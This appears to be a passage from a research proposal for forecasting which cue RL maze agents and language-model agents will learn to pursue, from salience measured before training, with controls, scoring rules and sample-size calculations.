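Two studies of fine-tuning suggest how accurate such forecasts might be, although neither trained agents. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that how easily a relation could be read from a language model predicted how well new knowledge built on that relation would generalize. For one model, the correlation was about 0.92 in each of three repeats with new seeds. Predicting which training runs would generalize well proved much harder in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*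 (2026). The tenth of runs that a probe rated highest contained 7 of the 15 that later generalized well, so about one in four runs in that group did so, compared with 5.4 per cent overall. A forecaster may therefore be good at predicting which cue agents will usually learn to follow but bad at predicting which seeds will be exceptions.

The maze study proposed here combines parts of existing experiments with a forecast that the researchers register before training any agent. Its numbers are suggestions.

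### A maze with adjustable cues

The 5 by 5 maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek built is a good base because training an agent in it took only about 40 minutes. Experimenters would draw each square 16 pixels wide, as Brown and Young did, in a frame somewhat larger than the maze. Each object would have a grey outline with a coloured patch inside it, so that they could make colour and shape stronger or weaker separately.

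| Cue | What marks the target | How to change the cue's salience |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | The colour of the patch | Enlarge or shrink the patch |
| Shape | The form of the outline | Make the two outlines more or less alike |
| Size | A larger outline | Change the ratio between the two sizes |
| Position | The top right square | Keep the maze in one place on the screen, shift it slightly between levels, or shift it widely |

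Four cues make six pairs. Each cue has three settings, so each pair has nine versions, making 54 tasks in total. In each task, the two chosen cues mark the target in every training level, and the other two vary at random.

The settings are meant to reverse the forecast within a pair. A large patch with two similar outlines should favour colour, while a tiny patch with very different outlines should favour shape. Someone who always predicts colour would be wrong about half the time. Hermann and colleagues used the same approach when they amplified one cue without making it more predictive.

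Every training level also needs a decoy that has neither cue and ends the episode without a reward when touched. If the target were the only object in the maze, an agent could earn full reward by going to any object at all, and that goal would not be on the forecaster's list.

In a further 18 tasks, three from each pair, one cue would be separate from the target in 5 per cent of levels. This would give the agent a small reason to prefer the more predictive cue. In the main 54 tasks, the researchers would need to check that the reward never favours one cue over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides an exact test, in which a level fails to separate two goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. The maze is small enough for a program to solve each level and apply this test.

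### From a measurement to a probability

To measure a cue's salience, the researchers would train a copy of the agent's network, with the same starting weights, on labelled frames. Each frame would show two objects that differ only in that cue, and the label would be the best first step towards the object that has it. For position, the two objects would look the same, but one would be in the top right square. All four measurements require the network to find a route, so differences between them should come mostly from the cues.

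The score would be the code length, L. The researchers could also train a small probe on the untrained network's representation. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), code length from a probe is more stable and informative than the results of standard probes. But a probe leaves the representation fixed, whereas the agent will change it during training, so the main measure should be the code length from the copy of the whole network. The researchers have to choose the main measure before they see any results.

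Researchers would measure each cue's salience on frames from two policies. The first is a random policy, which moves the mouse all over the maze, roughly as an untrained agent does. The second is a path-finding program, which provides frames from skilled play without any reinforcement learning. The program doesn't have to favour either cue, since both mark the same object. If the cues rank differently on the two sets of frames, the researchers should register both rankings as competing predictions.

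A ranking alone can't be scored as a probability. One simple conversion for cues A and B is

p(A) = L_Bᵏ / (L_Aᵏ + L_Bᵏ)

where k sets how confident the forecast is. Suppose cue A takes 200 bits and cue B takes 400. With k = 1, the forecast is that 67 per cent of agents will follow A, and with k = 3 it is 89 per cent.

If the researchers choose k by looking at trained agents, their forecast is fitted. They could instead choose k using classifiers on tasks set aside for this purpose, which involves no reinforcement learning. The forecasts will then be overconfident if agents vary more between seeds than classifiers do, and this will be visible in the scores.

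The researchers would use a time-stamped register to publish the probabilities, conflict tests and rules for excluding agents. For each task, they would give one forecast for agents in general and another for each seed, based on that seed's starting weights.

Using separate seeds for the starting weights and the training levels would help. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, one seed determined both. If agents with identical starting weights follow different cues because they trained on different levels, no measurement of the untrained network could have predicted the difference.

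### Four ways to train the same network

If the forecasts fail for agents, the reason could be a poor measure of salience or something about reinforcement learning. Training the same network in four ways would help show which.

| Arm | Where its frames come from | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Frame classifier | A fixed set of frames with the mouse placed at random | The best first step in each frame |
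| Imitator | The routes of a path-finding expert | The expert's steps |
| Logged learner | The training experience of an agent, in its original order | That agent's steps, weighted by how well they turned out |
| Agent | Its own current policy | Rewards |

All four networks output a probability for each move, so the same conflict tests work for all of them. The main result should be the first move at a square where the routes to the two objects split, because over a whole route a network may make a small mistake, reach a square unlike those in its training, and fail for reasons unrelated to the cues.

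The frame classifier and the imitator both learn from correct answers, so if they follow different cues, the cause must be where their frames come from. The imitator's frames come from an expert's route, which passes through some squares much more often than others.

The logged learner doesn't get correct answers. Early in training, its frames show an agent wandering and rarely finding the target. A difference between the imitator and the logged learner would therefore show the effect of learning from unskilled, rewarded trial and error. The researchers could shuffle the log in some runs to test whether the order of the experience matters as well as its content.

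The agent and the logged learner receive the same kind of experience, but only the agent's choices affect what it experiences next. If the two learn different things, that would suggest the cause is the feedback between policy and data, which classifiers lack.

A version of the logged arm already exists. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on identical batches in the same order, but only one network in each pair chose the actions. They used Double DQN, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to play well. After 100 million steps, the two networks disagreed about the best action in more than 75 per cent of situations on average.

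This is a serious problem for the proposed study, because if a learner trained on logged data can't navigate, we can't tell which cue it follows. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute most of the passive network's failure to wrong estimates for actions that the active network rarely tried. Its performance collapsed even when it learned to predict returns by ordinary regression. But when it learned to copy the active network's outputs, the performance gap between the two networks shrank greatly, and in some games it closed.

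The learner trained on logged data should therefore predict the agent's moves rather than their value. Each move would get a positive weight that rises with its advantage, such as exp(A). With negative weights, the network could keep lowering the probability of a bad move even after that move had become unlikely, because it trains on the same data without collecting new experience.

This learning rule differs from PPO, and that difference alone could change the preferred cue. To rule that out, the researchers could let some logged learners gather 10, 50 or 100 per cent of their data themselves while keeping the rule the same. Ostrovski and colleagues found that 10 to 20 per cent of self-generated data substantially reduced the passive network's disadvantage, and 50 per cent removed it. If the preferred cue changes as the self-generated share rises, and the learners that gather no data navigate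 well enough to be tested, the learning rule can't have caused the change.

The logged arm also allows a test of whether starting weights or experience determine the outcome. The test would use two agents from the same task, one that learned to follow colour and one that learned to follow shape. Each agent's log would be used to train a new network that begins with the other agent's starting weights. If the new networks follow the same cues as the agents that produced their logs, experience determined the outcome. If they follow the same cues as the agents whose starting weights they share, the starting weights determined it, and measuring the network before training might predict which cue it will follow.

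The starting weights should matter more in the 54 main tasks, where the coloured object also has the right shape. Any route to that object fits both cues, so the log gives little evidence of which one the agent was following. Experience can matter more in the 18 tasks where colour and shape sometimes point to different objects.

### Controls

Drawing the frames at the size the network receives would prevent objects from vanishing when the picture shrinks. Each object also needs to be tested alone in the maze. If an agent can't find the shape-only object there, its choices between objects don't show that it prefers colour to shape.

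A test with invisible objects would show what the agent does without a cue. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents reached invisible objects in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement, so they had evidently learned some way of searching the maze. The researchers suggest that agents in the original mazes, where the target often disappeared, may have learned a rule such as following the left wall. The list of candidate goals should include such rules.

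The colour channels are harder to deal with. A grey background would make every patch visible in all three channels, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents lost much more of their capability on grey. Researchers could instead run each colour task in three versions, rotating the contents of the red, green and blue channels by one place each time. If the preferred cue changes between versions, the agents are responding to a channel rather than to colour in general. Researchers should measure salience in the same three versions, so that the measurement could predict any such change.

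How often agents touch an object by accident depends on the layout of the maze, so the 20 per cent rate in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes won't apply everywhere. The researchers would put an invisible object in each task and count how often agents touch it on the way to a visible one. They would use this rate for any result based on complete routes. Scoring the first move at a fork avoids most of the problem.

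Reward density can't explain which cue the agent prefers within any of the 54 main tasks, because both cues are on the same object and an untrained agent reaches them equally often. Reward density can still differ between tasks, since a target in the corner, for example, may be harder to reach by accident than one in a random square. The researchers would count how often an untrained agent earns a reward in each task and adjust the starting squares until the rates are similar. They would then repeat a few tasks with the mouse starting further away. If this changes the preferred cue, salience alone can't predict the preference, because the cues have not changed.

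The last control is for capability. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that mean episode length can be misleading, because an agent that gets stuck in some levels can have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4. A better rule might require the agent to reach one of the objects within 20 steps in at least 90 per cent of conflict levels.

In the experiment with GPT-2, when the target feature was very hard to extract and many training prompts contained only the spurious feature, the model seemed to learn to act as if the target were never there. Failed runs may therefore be most common in the tasks where salience matters most, so excluding them could distort the results. The researchers should report every excluded agent and calculate the scores both without these agents and with each one counted against the forecast.

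### Scoring the forecasts

For each agent i, let yᵢ be 1 if it prefers cue A and 0 if it prefers cue B, and let pᵢ be the forecast probability of A. The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The log score depends on how much probability the forecast gave to what happened:

Log = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both. The log score punishes confident mistakes much more heavily:

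| Forecast for A | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Log score if right | Log score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Correctly forecasting a weak preference barely improves the expected score. If 60 per cent of agents prefer A and the forecaster gives exactly that probability, the expected Brier score is 0.24, against 0.25 for even odds. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent correctly identifies the more common preference but scores 0.33, which is worse than even odds. The choice between reasonable scores may matter less. Brown and Young's models ranked in a consistent order under the Brier score and several other measures.

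The salience forecast needs to be compared with three baselines. One is equal odds, which gives each cue a 50 per cent probability of being the one the agent learns to pursue. This baseline would be hard to beat if what agents learn is mostly random.

A forecast based on predictivity alone favours the cue that accompanies the target more often. The researchers would convert it to a probability using the same classifiers that they used to choose k. In the main 54 tasks, this forecast gives the cues equal odds. In the other 18, it could compete seriously with a forecast based only on salience, which might favour a conspicuous cue that the agent has learned from its rewards to ignore.

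The third baseline uses weights fitted to other agents, as in Brown and Young's model. The researchers would fit them to agents from some tasks and use them to forecast the behavior of agents in the rest. This should be the hardest baseline to beat, because it is based on how real agents behaved. It also covers simple rules such as "position beats appearance", since a large weight for position has the same effect. But it requires trained agents. A salience forecast that was nearly as accurate would still be useful, because it could be made for a new game before anyone had trained an agent on it.

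### How many agents?

Suppose researchers train 10 agents and test each on 1,000 levels. If they treat the 10,000 episodes as independent, the standard error of the average preference is about 0.005. But episodes from the same agent mostly repeat that agent's preference, so the sample size is effectively the number of agents. If preferences vary between agents with a standard deviation of 0.3, the real standard error is at least 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, however many levels each agent plays.

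How many agents a task needs depends on how strong the preference is. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real preference, the usual approximation is

n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the share expected by chance and p₁ is the true share. To tell 60 per cent from 50 per cent:

n = [ (1.96 × 0.500 + 0.84 × 0.490) / 0.10 ]² ≈ 13.92² ≈ 194

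At 40 minutes each, 194 agents would take about 129 hours on one graphics processor. By the same formula, distinguishing a stronger preference of 80 per cent from 50 per cent would take only 20 agents.

A sensible plan is therefore to train 20 agents in each of the 72 tasks. Training all 1,440 would take about 960 hours if the larger frames don't slow training down. The researchers could then train 194 agents in a few tasks where the registered forecast is close to even. When comparing forecasting methods, they should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, since agents in the same task share much of the same forecast.

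Rare agents need a different calculation. If one agent in 500 behaves in some unusual way, the chance of getting at least one among n agents is 1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,496.4

This rounds up to 1,497 agents, or about 1,000 hours for a single task. With 512 agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek had a 64 per cent chance of including any particular kind of outlier that occurs in one agent in 500. The 1,440 agents in the main study would not substitute for this larger sample, because they are spread over 72 tasks.

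### What the results would mean

The results could come out in several ways, and more than one row of this table could apply.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Salience beats equal odds and predictivity in agents, and comes close to fitted weights | Salience gives a real advance prediction, at least in mazes like these |
| Salience fails even for frame classifiers | The measure is poor, so the study says little about reinforcement learning |
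| Salience works for the frame classifier but not for the imitator | The squares along a route change which cue is easiest to use |
| Salience works for the frame classifier and imitator but not for the logged learner | Learning from rewarded trial and error changes which cue wins |
| Salience works for every arm except the agent | Gathering its own data changes what the agent learns, provided the logged learner kept its capability |
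| Fitted weights work but salience does not | Agents have regular preferences, but this measure doesn't capture their cause |
| Agents in most tasks split almost evenly, and no method beats equal odds | Chance decides, and forecasts can only give probabilities |
| Forecasts for tasks work but forecasts for individual seeds do not | Salience predicts the typical agent but can't identify exceptions |
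| Many capable agents follow neither cue | The list of candidate goals was incomplete |
| The preferred cue changes when the mouse starts further away | A forecast has to include the density or delay of reward |

### A second study with language-model agents

Training with hundreds of seeds is much harder for large language models, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for the most advanced ones. A study of language-model agents should therefore test many cues with a few seeds each. It would treat each cue as one data point and test whether a measurement taken before training predicts how strongly the cue influences the trained agent.

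An approximate formula for the number of cues needed to detect a correlation r with 80 per cent power is

n = 3 + (2.80 / artanh r)²

By this formula, an experiment with the six tags that Yang and colleagues used would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.92 or higher. Using 24 tags would lower that threshold to 0.55 and, with three seeds for each tag, would take 72 training runs.

The set-up could otherwise follow Yang and colleagues, but with two kinds of question on which the model clearly improves with training. In the original experiment, the model didn't clearly improve on the maths problems.

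Before reinforcement learning, the researchers would record three numbers for each tag:

- the code length that a probe needs to detect the tag in the model's representation
- the change in the probability of a tool call when the tag is added
- the rate at which the model already calls the tool without the tag

Yang and colleagues' untrained model almost never searched on maths problems, so detecting the change in probability requires a more sensitive measurement than counting searches. The researchers could measure the probability that the model gives to the marker that opens a search call, which can rise tenfold without producing a single search in the sample.

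Even if salience appears to predict which tags gain influence, the model's starting rate of searching could explain the result. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so a tag might gain influence because the model already tends to search, whatever the tag says. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models towards or against a target behaviour before reinforcement learning, which raised or lowered the behaviour's initial probability. The second study could test the starting-rate explanation by doing the same with searching and using three versions of the starting model. If the tags' influence depends on the version and hardly at all on their measured salience, the starting rate is the better predictor.

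After training, each agent would face some questions with a suitable tag, some with a misleading one and some with none. The image-rating experiment in *Of Chains and Gains* shows why all three are needed, since a test with only helpful cues would have made reliance on the cues look like better judgement. Training with the text cues improved the model's ranking of images for all four cues when they pointed the right way, but all four models did worse than their controls when the researchers reversed the cues.

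Some of the tasks should involve goals as well as tools. In a text game, the model could earn a reward for carrying the right object to a counter. In training, the right object would always be the heaviest and the only one with a blue label. In the conflict test, one object would be the heaviest and another would have the blue label. The researchers would register a forecast for each pair of properties, as in the maze.

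Researchers could then change a cue's salience, measure it again and make a new forecast. For example, they could briefly give the model ordinary training, with no tools or rewards, to detect a tag that it had found hard to extract. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* gives some reason to expect an effect. It found that transferring the internal representation of a model that generalized well into one that didn't led the second model to generalize after fine-tuning, whereas transferring only the first model's behaviour did not help. If the tag gains as much influence over the agent as forecast, and equally long training on an unrelated tag has no such effect, that would be evidence that extractability causes the preference.
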